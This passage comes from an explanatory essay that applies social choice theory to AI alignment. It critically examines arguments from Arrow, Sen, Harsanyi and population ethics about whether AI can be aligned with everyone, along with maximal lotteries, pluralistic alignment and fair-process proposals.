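Another way to deal with cycles is to choose responses at random instead of ranking them. A lottery assigns a probability to each response. It is maximal if, when we draw one response from it and another from any other lottery, on average at least half of annotators prefer the first. Such a lottery always exists, by the same theorem that guarantees optimal strategies in zero-sum games.

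Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery picks A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. Compared with always answering A, it loses by 20 points when it picks B and wins by 20 points when it picks C, so these cancel out. The wins and losses also cancel out against always answering B or always answering C.

Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by researchers at Google DeepMind, applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, rather than to score each response. They then train a language model to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent, often by having it compete with versions of itself. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no other constraints, the solution is a maximal lottery.

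This method has advantages over ordinary RLHF. If one response beats every other by majority vote, it always chooses that response, so it chooses A in the 60–40 example. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't affect the other responses' probabilities, because the copy and the original share the original's probability.

Maximal lotteries also do better on worst-case welfare. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, who assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how reliably they choose the response they prefer. When η is large, even a tiny difference in utility decides the choice, so choices reveal little about how much annotators care. In the worst case, the best possible average utility is then about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves, and no rule using one comparison per annotator can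 guarantee a better ratio. For RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the worst-case ratio is at least about η and could grow as fast as η².

Lotteries have drawbacks too. When there is a cycle at the top, a majority would have preferred another response to whichever one the model draws. Irrelevant options can still matter, since without C the lottery above would always choose A over B. Near-duplicates can also change the lottery, however similar they are. Because a maximal lottery isn't a random dictatorship, Gibbard's theorem on lotteries implies that annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

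*Statistical Impossibility* presents Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, because the solution mixes several responses whenever none beats all the others. In its models, a response that beats all the others becomes less likely to exist as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, having a hundred times as many responses makes it roughly ten times less likely. But if such a response does exist, it takes all the probability and the minority gets nothing. In one of the paper's examples, this happens with a response that wins its three comparisons with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which preserves some variety, but how much depends partly on what the original model tended to say.

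## Do the theorems show that alignment with everyone is impossible?

No way of training a model on people's rankings can meet all of Arrow's conditions. Whether that prevents an AI system from being aligned with everyone depends on what that alignment requires. Mishra argues that a democratic process can't achieve alignment with everyone through RLHF, and recommends building models for specific groups of users instead. In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) define alignment with everyone as never doing anything that some group finds morally unacceptable. They argue that when groups disagree, no single policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each context) can do this.

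### One voting rule or many?

Mishra assumes that the annotators are representative of a model's users, so his argument doesn't depend on biased sampling. In his example, annotators rank three outputs.

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 45% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 25% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Mishra says that plurality voting picks output 1, while a majority rule using the full rankings picks output 2. He seems to have swapped the names of the rules. Plurality voting picks output 2, which has 45% of the first choices. Instant runoff removes output 3, whose supporters prefer 1 to 2, so output 1 wins by 55% to 45%. Pairwise majority voting picks no winner, because 55% prefer output 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. The mistake doesn't affect his point that the winner depends on the rule.

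Mishra then asks which rule is best, and concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is "no unique voting rule" that treats annotators equally. This could mean that there is no such rule or that there are several. Arrow proved that no rule meets all five of his conditions, but equal treatment isn't one of them. Plurality voting, instant runoff, the Borda count and ranked pairs all treat annotators equally, and these examples are enough to show that there are several such rules, without Arrow's theorem.

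One of those rules may still be the best. In Mishra's example, plurality voting, the Borda count and ranked pairs all select output 2. If we accept Maskin's axioms, the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies them, although it breaks one of Arrow's conditions.

Mishra's first policy recommendation is that developers disclose their voting rule in the model card, a document describing how a model works and how its developers trained it. The recommendation depends only on the fact that different rules can give different results, so two companies could collect identical preferences and train different models. This can happen with existing methods, since training on every annotator's vote follows the Borda count, while training on the majority's choice for each pair follows the Copeland rule. Mishra adds that it would be simplest for all developers to use the same rule, though he doesn't know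 how they would agree on one.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Mishra's case against universal alignment also relies on a theorem from Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen starts from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you want pink walls in your home, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the theorem with Sen's story of two men, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would rather make Prude read it. Prude wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

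| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book. Lewd's right puts "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and Prude's right puts "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so weak Pareto puts "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", which completes a cycle.

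Sen's theorem generalises this. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have a pair of options on which their own preference always prevails. No rule can satisfy minimal liberalism, unrestricted domain and weak Pareto and always avoid cycles. Mishra calls this result stronger than Arrow's because it needs fewer conditions. Sen's theorem doesn't require Independence or full transitivity, but it does require minimal liberalism, which Arrow's theorem does not.

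The usual escapes change one of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The cycle needs meddlesome preferences. If each man cared only about his own reading, Lewd could read the book and neither would object.
- **Weak Pareto.** Society could let Lewd read the book although both men would prefer Prude to read it, on the grounds that their agreement comes from a wish to control each other.
- **Minimal liberalism.** Some critics reject Sen's definition of a right. On their view, Prude's right lets him refuse the book but doesn't dictate how society ranks the outcomes. He could then give up his right in a trade, as Gibbard suggested in 1974, by agreeing to read the book if Lewd doesn't.

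The trade gives both men an outcome they prefer, but somebody may have to enforce it, because once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread. Donald Saari and Anne Petron propose a different limit on rights, under which a person's preference prevails only if the choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. They interpret Sen's cycles as signs that people's choices are causing trouble for one another.

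According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can still arise when rights take account of how differently people can understand the same events. Some theorists had hoped that this change would remove the conflict.

### Sen's theorem applied to a chatbot

Mishra replaces the book with three statements a chatbot could make about a political party: that it is fascist (output 1), that it isn't (output 2), and that its agenda is too complicated to classify (output 3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this leads to an inconsistency.

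This example contains no inconsistency. A and B agree only in preferring output 3 to output 1, so the ranking 2, 3, 1 respects that shared preference and both of the rights Mishra describes. To recreate Sen's cycle, B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3. A's right would then put 3 above 1, B's right would put 2 above 3, and both annotators would prefer 1 to 2.

Even in the corrected example, what a chatbot tells everyone about a party isn't a private matter, so neither annotator has an obvious right to decide it. A better example from Mishra is a student who doesn't want a classroom assistant to use language the student considers racist. If the assistant talks to each student separately, the student can reasonably claim a say over their own conversations.

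Mishra concludes that any AI agent trained by RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". This doesn't follow from Sen's theorem, which guarantees only that for some profile of preferences, a rule will create a cycle, override somebody's right or override a unanimous preference. The theorem doesn't show that actual users have such preferences, let alone that every user loses something. Other authors have nevertheless repeated the stronger claim. For instance, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites Mishra for the view that RLHF "must necessarily override personal preferences".

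### Does a narrow group escape?

Mishra's remedy is to build many models, each aligned with a particular group or designed for a particular task. But Arrow's theorem applies to any group of two or more people choosing among at least three options, so it applies to a model for one school's teachers as well as to a model for the whole world.

Reddy's student essay, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, offers a more promising interpretation, in which Mishra recommends models for "homogenous users". That is a domain restriction, because it assumes that people in the same group won't hold the combinations of preferences that cause trouble. On this reading, narrowing works because group members are similar, regardless of the group's size.

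Mishra's table of rankings shows how well this can work. If developers give each of the three blocs of annotators its own model, every annotator gets their first choice, whereas a single shared output can be the first choice of at most 45%. But if developers divide people by age instead, and each age group contains the three blocs in the same proportions as the population, every group has the same cycle as the population. Developers who want to avoid cycles by narrowing therefore need evidence about preferences within each group. They also have to decide where to put people who belong to several groups, such as a nurse whose religious and professional norms conflict.

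Narrowing a model's task can also help. If annotators only decide whether a chatbot may use a certain word, they have two options, and majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions. The problem returns when the model must choose among several complete answers.

Separate models don't avoid Sen's paradox either. Suppose Ann and Bob can each decide whether their own assistant swears. Ann doesn't want hers to swear, but she cares even more that Bob's doesn't. Bob wants his to swear, but he wants Ann's to swear even more.

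| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Neither swears | Only Ann's swears | Only Bob's swears | Both swear |
| Bob | Both swear | Only Ann's swears | Only Bob's swears | Neither swears |

If each chooses freely, only Bob's assistant swears, but both would prefer that only Ann's did. Giving people their own models therefore respects their rights but violates weak Pareto, just as letting Lewd read the book does. A single model with a personal setting for swearing would produce the same result. If Ann and Bob each cared only about their own assistant, either separate models or a single adjustable one would suit them both. So Sen's theorem gives no reason to prefer many narrow models to one adjustable model.

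Reddy also reports a reply by the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, who deny that Arrow's theorem requires giving up on aligning AI with society as a whole. They suggest that AI systems should follow the preferences most people share, such as avoiding loss of life, and fall back on fundamental rights where society is divided. Reddy objects that Sen's theorem shows that rights can conflict with weak Pareto. But Korinek and Balwit could accept that conflict and let a right prevail over a meddlesome preference, even a unanimous one. Their proposal is incomplete, because people disagree about which rights they have, but Sen's theorem doesn't make it impossible.

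### Disagreement about a single action

Habib and colleagues don't ask for a collective ranking. In their model, each group classifies every action in every context as acceptable or unacceptable. A policy achieves universal moral alignment if it only ever takes actions that all groups accept. Their first proposition says that no policy can do this under three assumptions: 

- Internal consistency: each group has a consistent moral framework.
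- Non-trivial disagreement: in some context, one group accepts an action that another rejects.
- Non-optional response: the policy takes only actions that at least one group accepts.

The proposition doesn't follow from these assumptions. Suppose two groups use a chatbot that suggests dinner recipes. One group accepts pork and the other doesn't, but both accept lentil soup. All three assumptions hold, and a chatbot that always suggests lentil soup is acceptable to everyone. Habib and colleagues describe the groups' frameworks as "irreconcilably disjoint" in some contexts, but their assumption about disagreement requires only a dispute over one action.

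The theorems require a context in which no action is acceptable to every group. This can happen even if any two groups could agree on an action.

| Group | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and B |
| 2 | B and C |
| 3 | A and C |

Groups 1 and 2 could settle on B, groups 2 and 3 on C, and groups 1 and 3 on A, but no option is acceptable to all three groups, so no policy can be universally aligned in this case. This follows from the definition of universal alignment, without any theorem from social choice theory.

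The assumption about responses is meant to exclude a model that satisfies everyone by refusing to act. But as Habib and colleagues write it, a refusal is allowed if at least one group accepts it. If every group accepts a refusal in some context, refusing counts as universal alignment there. Someone could reasonably call such a model useless, but excluding it would take a separate requirement that the model be helpful.

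*Mission Impossible* later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, with an abstract that omits the preprint's statement that the problem is a structural limit and "not merely an engineering bottleneck". The claim that no single policy can satisfy groups whose judgments conflict over the same actions remains, so the lentil soup example is a counterexample to this abstract too.

### How much do acceptable answers overlap?

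The argument could still succeed if groups rarely accept the same answers. Habib and colleagues cite research on cultural differences in norms, but they don't measure how often a chatbot could give a response that every group would accept. *Justice After Identity* (2026) says that people's moral judgments form several clusters based on incompatible values. Even if they do, people with incompatible values can accept the same answer for different reasons.

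The preference data developers usually collect can't show how much overlap there is between the responses different groups accept. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, and Group 1 prefers A while Group 2 prefers B. Both groups might accept both responses, or each might reject the other's favourite. The comparisons are the same in either case, but universal alignment is easy in the first and impossible in the second. Habib and colleagues recognise this weakness of pairwise comparisons and recommend also collecting "approval sets" and vetoes, so that people can mark several responses as acceptable or rule some out. Conitzer and colleagues note that social choice theorists already study ways of combining approvals.

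The chatbot data in *Algorithmic Impact* offer some indirect evidence, since conflicts between a passionate minority and a mildly opposed majority weren't common. But the data don't show how often everyone would accept the same response, because a group can reject a response without being a passionate minority.

The overlap probably varies a lot between questions. Everyone might accept thousands of different answers to a question about boiling an egg. When someone asks whether abortion is wrong, an answer that explains both sides might satisfy many people on each side, but others may see a neutral answer as a moral failure. Developers could measure how often an overlap exists by asking people from different groups to approve or reject the same responses, then counting the prompts with at least one response that no group rejects. The result would depend on how they divide people into groups,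 since finer divisions can only make universal acceptance harder.

### Why would a policy be uniform?

Habib and colleagues then argue that combining groups' values can produce a policy that is misaligned with everyone. They assume strict intolerance, meaning there are as many actions as groups and each group accepts only its own action. They say the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a learning algorithm that maximises fairness or welfare will then choose each action equally often.

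The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about strategic voting under rules that don't use chance. It doesn't cover what a learning algorithm will do, so it doesn't show that alignment with everyone is impossible.

Maximising total welfare doesn't lead to a uniform policy either. Under strict intolerance, every action satisfies exactly one group. If welfare is the number of satisfied groups, it therefore equals one under every policy, and a policy that always favours one group does as well as a uniform one. If larger groups count for more, the best policy always chooses the largest group's action, so it is perfectly aligned with that group.

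A uniform policy does follow from trying to make the least satisfied group as well off as possible. With five groups, each gets its way 20% of the time, and any other policy leaves some group with less. Random dictatorship with an equal chance for each group would have the same effect. Developers could have good reasons to choose such a policy, but those reasons would be about fairness.

The definition of universal misalignment also holds policies to a very strict standard. A policy is universally misaligned if, for every group, there is some context in which the policy has any chance of doing something that group rejects. If there are five groups, a chatbot that offends each of them in just one conversation out of a million is universally misaligned, and so is a chatbot that offends all five in every conversation. Someone choosing between them would need to know how often and how badly each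 one fails.

### How many groups can one policy satisfy?

Habib and colleagues relax strict intolerance by letting groups give actions scores from 0 to 1. A policy is aligned with a group if its average score for that group reaches a minimum, τ. Each group gives its favourite action a score of 1 and all other actions a low score, ε, which represents how far the groups' values overlap. If there are N groups with different favourites, and the policy chooses each favourite equally often, every group's average score is

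1/N + (1 − 1/N)ε = ε + (1 − ε)/N.

The score falls as the number of groups rises, and drops below τ when N exceeds (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). For example, if the overlap ε is 0.2 and the minimum τ is 0.4, the limit is 0.8/0.2 = 4 groups.

| Number of groups | How often each group's favourite occurs | Each group's score | Reaches the minimum of 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 | Yes |
| 4 | 25% | 0.40 | Yes |
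| 5 | 20% | 0.36 | No |
| 10 | 10% | 0.28 | No |

With five groups, the uniform policy is misaligned with all of them. But developers could choose each of four groups' favourites 25% of the time and never choose the fifth group's favourite. The four groups would then score 0.4 and the fifth 0.2. So misalignment with everyone results from insisting on a uniform policy, and developers who want to satisfy as many groups as possible can satisfy four out of five.

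The limit does mean that no policy can satisfy all five groups under these assumptions, because each needs its favourite at least 25% of the time, which adds up to 125%. This result is more solid than the first proposition because it doesn't depend on counting a single lapse as failure. Finding more common ground would let developers satisfy more groups. Raising the overlap from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the limit from four groups to seven, and at 0.4 any number of groups would be satisfied.

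However, the calculation leaves out compromises, because it assumes that each group gives every action except its favourite a low score. Suppose the five groups also have an option that none of them loves but all of them score at 0.6. A policy that always chooses this option satisfies all five groups, and would satisfy a thousand groups that scored it the same way.

Universal alignment is still possible when one group has sharp preferences, if the other groups are flexible. For example, four people who eat anything can have dinner with a vegetarian by choosing a vegetarian restaurant. Habib and colleagues are therefore wrong to also claim that a single group with sharp preferences is enough to make universal alignment impossible.

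### Giving people different answers

If no single answer suits everyone, an AI system could give more than one. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies policies that give each user a list of k responses. It proves that, under some such policy, a randomly chosen user will find the list at least as good as any given single response with a probability of at least k/(k + 1).

| Responses on the list | Guaranteed probability |
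|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

Suppose people judge a list by its best response. If someone draws k + 1 responses independently from the same distribution and sets one aside, leaving a list of k, then by symmetry the one set aside is better than all the others with probability at most 1/(k + 1). The theorem that guarantees maximal lotteries then implies that a single way of drawing up lists keeps this probability at or below 1/(k + 1) for every response.

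In Condorcet's profile, three voters rank responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Whichever single response a chatbot gives, a majority prefers another. But if the chatbot lists both A and B, only voter 3 would rather have C, so no majority can object to the list, even though the preferences still form a cycle.

A list helps only if people can choose from it separately. An AI agent that books a restaurant for five people has to pick one for the whole group. Someone outside the conversation may also object to a response on the list, for instance one that helps a user stalk them. The theorem measures what the population would like to receive, and doesn't let a potential victim veto a response.

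Offering several responses is one form of pluralistic alignment, which aims to serve people with different values without first merging those values into a single target. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes three kinds of pluralism, namely Overton, steerable and distributional. Each reduces the need for agreement but leaves developers with choices to make.

| Type of pluralism | What the model does | What developers still have to decide |
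|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable answers | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Adopts the values of a particular user or group | Which values people may choose, and what happens when they share a system |
| Distributional | Gives answers in the same proportions as a population would | Which population to copy, and whether to include harmful answers |

These choices matter most when one person's answer affects someone else. Suppose two flatmates share an assistant that controls the heating. One tells it to save energy and the other to keep the flat warm. The assistant can explain both views and adopt either one, but the flat can only have one temperature at a time. Giving each flatmate a separate assistant wouldn't help, since the two assistants would have to settle the same dispute.

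Pluralistic alignment therefore still needs a rule for conflicts, though not for every decision. The flatmates don't need to agree on what tone the assistant should use with each of them. A rule for only the conflicts may also be easier to design than a rule for everything. If the flatmates and their landlord disagree only about temperature, their preferences are probably single-peaked, and the median of their preferred temperatures is a strategy-proof compromise.

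*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* says that pluralistic approaches replace "one contested target with a multitude". *Justice After Identity* argues that moral alignment needs a procedure for resolving conflicts and distinguishing legitimate differences from preventable harm. It also warns that a single moderate answer can hide deep disagreement, which is a reason to show people several answers even when most would accept a compromise.

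### Can a fair process supply the rule?

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose that developers align AI with principles that come from a fair process. They reject two simpler targets, human intentions and the goal of being "helpful, honest and harmless". Neither gives enough guidance when an AI system affects several parties in different settings. For example, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whom the heating assistant should help when the flatmates disagree. They also think the usual justifications for these targets are the wrong kind.

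Their proposal develops an idea from Gabriel's earlier work. In a summary for Google DeepMind (2020), Gabriel wrote that the main task is to find principles that people with many different reasonable views could accept, rather than to find true moral principles and build them into AI. Even if we became very confident in one moral theory, he argued, others would still disagree.

A process can be fair without meeting all of Arrow's conditions. Suppose a town is divided over whether to build a library or a swimming pool, and everyone agrees to accept the result of a vote. The people who lose may accept the decision even though they still prefer the other building. With five possible buildings, the town would need a voting rule that sometimes breaks Independence, and people might accept that rule too. Arrow's theorem would defeat the proposal only if fairness required all his conditions.

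Großmann replied in November 2026 that the proposal "moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process". He considers it more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, so he isn't saying that a fair process is impossible, but he objects that people can disagree about processes too. Some might want one vote per user, others one vote per country, and others a panel of citizens chosen by lot. With three options, their preferences could form a cycle, and choosing a process to settle that dispute would raise the same question.

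This is a serious objection if people disagree about processes as much as about values. But moving a problem can make it easier, as it did for the town. Whether it does for AI depends on how many people would accept the result of a process they didn't design, which we can't learn from an impossibility theorem. Mishra's proposal moves the problem too, since somebody has to decide which groups get their own models and what those models may do to outsiders.

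A fair process also needs a starting list of candidate principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) takes up Gabriel and Keeling's question of how to draw principles from the people an AI affects. It points out that both discussion and voting need such a list, and that millions of people may express thousands of overlapping or conflicting views. A person or an algorithm has to reduce these to a manageable number. Leaving a principle off the list can change the result even if the vote is fair, as in Riker's examples of agenda control.

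Some existing methods may fall well short of Gabriel and Keeling's standard. In a 2025 article that the research group MINT summarises, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that when people reasonably disagree about a moral question, crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI neither give good enough grounds for believing that the AI's answer is right nor make that answer politically legitimate. Their criticism of these three methods leaves open whether a better process could do both.

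Developers would also need to repeat the process. Großmann points out that values change over time and that AI systems may help to change them, a possibility he calls "performative target shift". If people who talk to chatbots every day become more willing to let AI make decisions, a later vote might approve principles that the same people would once have rejected. Even if the process were fair at each step, people could reasonably worry that the AI had influenced its own instructions.

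Agreeing on principles also doesn't ensure that a model follows them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) divides misalignment into problems with a system's objectives, with the information people have about it, and with whose interests it serves. A fair process mainly addresses the last of these. Developers could still train the model on a poor measure of the agreed principles, or fail to notice when it breaks them. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a continuing task for institutions, which have to decide how much misalignment to tolerate and let the people affected challenge those decisions.

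## Must a coherent AI have one objective function, or none?

Even a process that everyone accepts has to produce something an AI system can follow. This is often an objective function, which gives every outcome a number so that the system can choose the action with the highest expected number. Two eliminative arguments reach opposite conclusions about such functions. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue against adding anything else people might want, such as a term for equality, to a friendly AI's objective function. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should have no objective function "in the strict mathematical sense".

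Both arguments start from valid theorems, so the dispute must be about the theorems' conditions. The most important condition is completeness, which Harsanyi assumes and Eckersley gives up. It says that of any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equally good.

### Why a weighted sum?

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) relies on expected utility theory, in which preferences between gambles follow a numerical scale. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the scale with fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, so we give them utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, an apple has a utility of 0.7. Any gamble's utility is the average of its outcomes'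 utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

Harsanyi's theorem needs three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences obey expected utility theory.
- Society's preferences obey it too.
- Pareto for gambles: if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers it, so does society.

It follows that society's utility for any outcome is w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where uᵢ is person i's utility and every weight wᵢ is positive. To see why, suppose Ann and Bob both like coconuts least, and consider two gambles on a coin toss.

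| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Separate luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob gets a strawberry |

Under either gamble, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the gambles, so by Pareto society is too. If social utility is zero when both get coconuts, the social utility of the apple and strawberry together must be the sum of their separate social utilities. Social utility is therefore the sum of a part for Ann and a part for Bob. Now suppose Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. By Pareto, society must rank Ann's gambles exactly as she does, so her part must be her own utility multiplied by some weight. The same argument applies to Bob's part.

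This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi considered only one profile. The weights could change whenever anyone's preferences did.

### What the sum leaves out

An AI that doesn't maximise such a sum must violate either expected utility theory or Pareto. This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to add a term for equality, but the coin tosses show why an egalitarian would dispute Pareto. With joint luck, Ann and Bob either both get fruit they like or both get coconuts, while separate luck guarantees that one does well and the other badly. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself can prefer joint luck, even though Ann and Bob are indifferent between the two. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that this is a principled reason to reject Pareto for gambles.

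In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected instead to the assumption about society. Suppose a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two people with equal claims, and is indifferent about which of them gets it. Under expected utility theory, the government must then also be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the good to the first person. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

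In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), Epstein and Segal dropped the assumption that rules out preferring a lottery for a good to giving it to one person outright. They instead assumed a preference for such lotteries and a symmetry condition. Social welfare is then a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, such as u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂. If the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other person, giving it to the first person scores 1. Tossing a fair coin for it scores 1.25, because each person's expected utility is 0.5.

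But once the coin has landed, handing over the good scores 1 again, while another toss scores 1.25. An AI that considered only the future would keep tossing. To avoid this, the AI could take into account that both people have already had their chance, or its developers could treat "winning a fair toss" and "being picked" as different outcomes. The second repair is compatible with Harsanyi's sum, but it shows that the sum excludes less than it seems to, because developers can include considerations like fairness in how they describe the outcomes.

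Sen and the economist John Weymark questioned whether Harsanyi had supported utilitarianism at all. Utilitarians add up well-being, while Harsanyi added up numbers that represent preferences between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider what happens if utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while a person with 10 and a person with none have about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but Harsanyi's sum ranks the equal outcome higher. That ranking gives priority to people who are badly off, as a rival theory to utilitarianism does.

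Greaves replies that the critics assume well-being already had a precise scale. Asking whether one gain in well-being is twice as large as another may be like asking whether one box is twice the size of another without saying whether size means length, area or volume. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to decide how gains in well-being compare.

A more practical problem for AI developers is that the theorem doesn't specify the weights. A sum in which one person counts a million times as much as anyone else meets all of Harsanyi's assumptions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rule this out by adding a principle of impartiality, under which it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. This requires comparing well-being between people. Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves developers with many objective functions to choose from.

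### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies what happens when they don't. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot could split the cake or give all of it to whoever was right about the colour.

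| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Actual total, whatever the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Give it to whoever guessed right | 27 | 27 | 30 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. But if the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights, it can't carry out the bet. The robot gives Alice everything if her share of the weight is above two-thirds, gives Bob everything if it is below one-third, and splits the cake in between. Critch and Russell show that ties at the boundaries don't make the bet possible.

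They prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can expect to do better without someone else expecting to do worse, exactly when it maximises a particular weighted sum of people's expected utilities at each step. Each person's expected utility is calculated from their own beliefs, and their weight is their starting weight multiplied by the probability they had given to what the robot has seen. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 9 to 1. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for splitting. If they disagreed just as strongly about something else and Alice was right again, the ratio would become 81 to 1. If everyone shares the same beliefs, the relative weights never change, and the policy maximises Harsanyi's sum.

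The bet is attractive only because each person thinks the other is wrong. Anyone with a single view about the colour, whatever it is, would expect splitting the cake to produce a higher total. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the general conflict. Society can respect unanimous preferences before the uncertainty is resolved, or it can apply the Pareto principle to the outcomes and use its own decision theory for the risks. The two approaches are compatible when the probabilities are given, but not when people form their own. Greaves reports an argument for the second approach, that people have authority over their tastes but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

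Critch and Russell's main motive is the hope that rival nations will share one AI system instead of racing to build their own. Nations are more likely to share if each expects to do well. But the agreement also has to last after the bets are settled, and a nation whose weight had fallen from 1/2 to 1/82 might want to leave.

### A cycle of populations

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population. Eckersley relies on theorems from population ethics, which concerns choices that affect how many people exist. He considers Arrow's theorem less of a problem because, in his view, it depends on constraints that may not apply to AI systems, such as a ban on comparing people's preferences and a need to prevent misreporting. Preventing misreporting isn't one of the theorem's conditions, but allowing interpersonal comparisons can avoid Arrow's result. Such comparisons don't solve the problem in population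 ethics, which remains even if an AI can measure everyone's welfare perfectly.

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that any ranking of populations that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three disturbing implications. The best known is Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Eckersley also presents a simpler theorem by the same philosopher, with four conditions:

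- **Quality:** At least one equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance addition:** Making everyone in a population better off and adding people with lives worth living doesn't make it worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** If a population contains some well-off people and enough badly off people, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at any given level between the two.
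- **Egalitarian dominance:** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the other, it is the better one.

The table shows how these conditions produce a cycle. It assumes that welfare levels of 1 to 3 are very low, that quality holds for population A, and that a billion people are enough for inequality aversion to apply.

| Population | People and their welfare | Why it is at least as good as the one above |
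|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | |
| B | 1 million at 101 and 1 billion at 1 | Dominance addition |
| C | 1.001 billion at 2 | Inequality aversion |
| D | 1.001 billion at 3 | Egalitarian dominance (it is strictly better) |

So D is better than A, but by quality A is at least as good as D.

Complete rankings of populations do exist, and each breaks at least one of the conditions.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Condition broken |
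|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 million | 1,101 million | 2,002 million | 3,003 million | Quality |
| Average welfare | 100 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 | Dominance addition |
| Total, after subtracting 5 per person | 95 million | −3,904 million | −3,003 million | −2,002 million | Dominance addition |

The last method also leads to what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding one person with a welfare of −1 lowers the score by 6, while adding two people who each have a welfare of 1 lowers it by 8, so by this method it is better to add the person whose life is worse than nothing.

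Developers could still choose one of these rankings and accept its drawbacks. Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while people are so uncertain and divided about which condition to give up. That is a reasonable judgment about politics and risk, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

It is also unclear how often the problem would arise. A system that allocates doctors' time will never have to choose between A and D. Eckersley replies that the same tensions already affect smaller decisions, such as trading length of life against quality of life. But a tension between two goals needn't produce a cycle, and this cycle requires adding a thousand badly off people for every well-off one.

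### Where do the gaps go?

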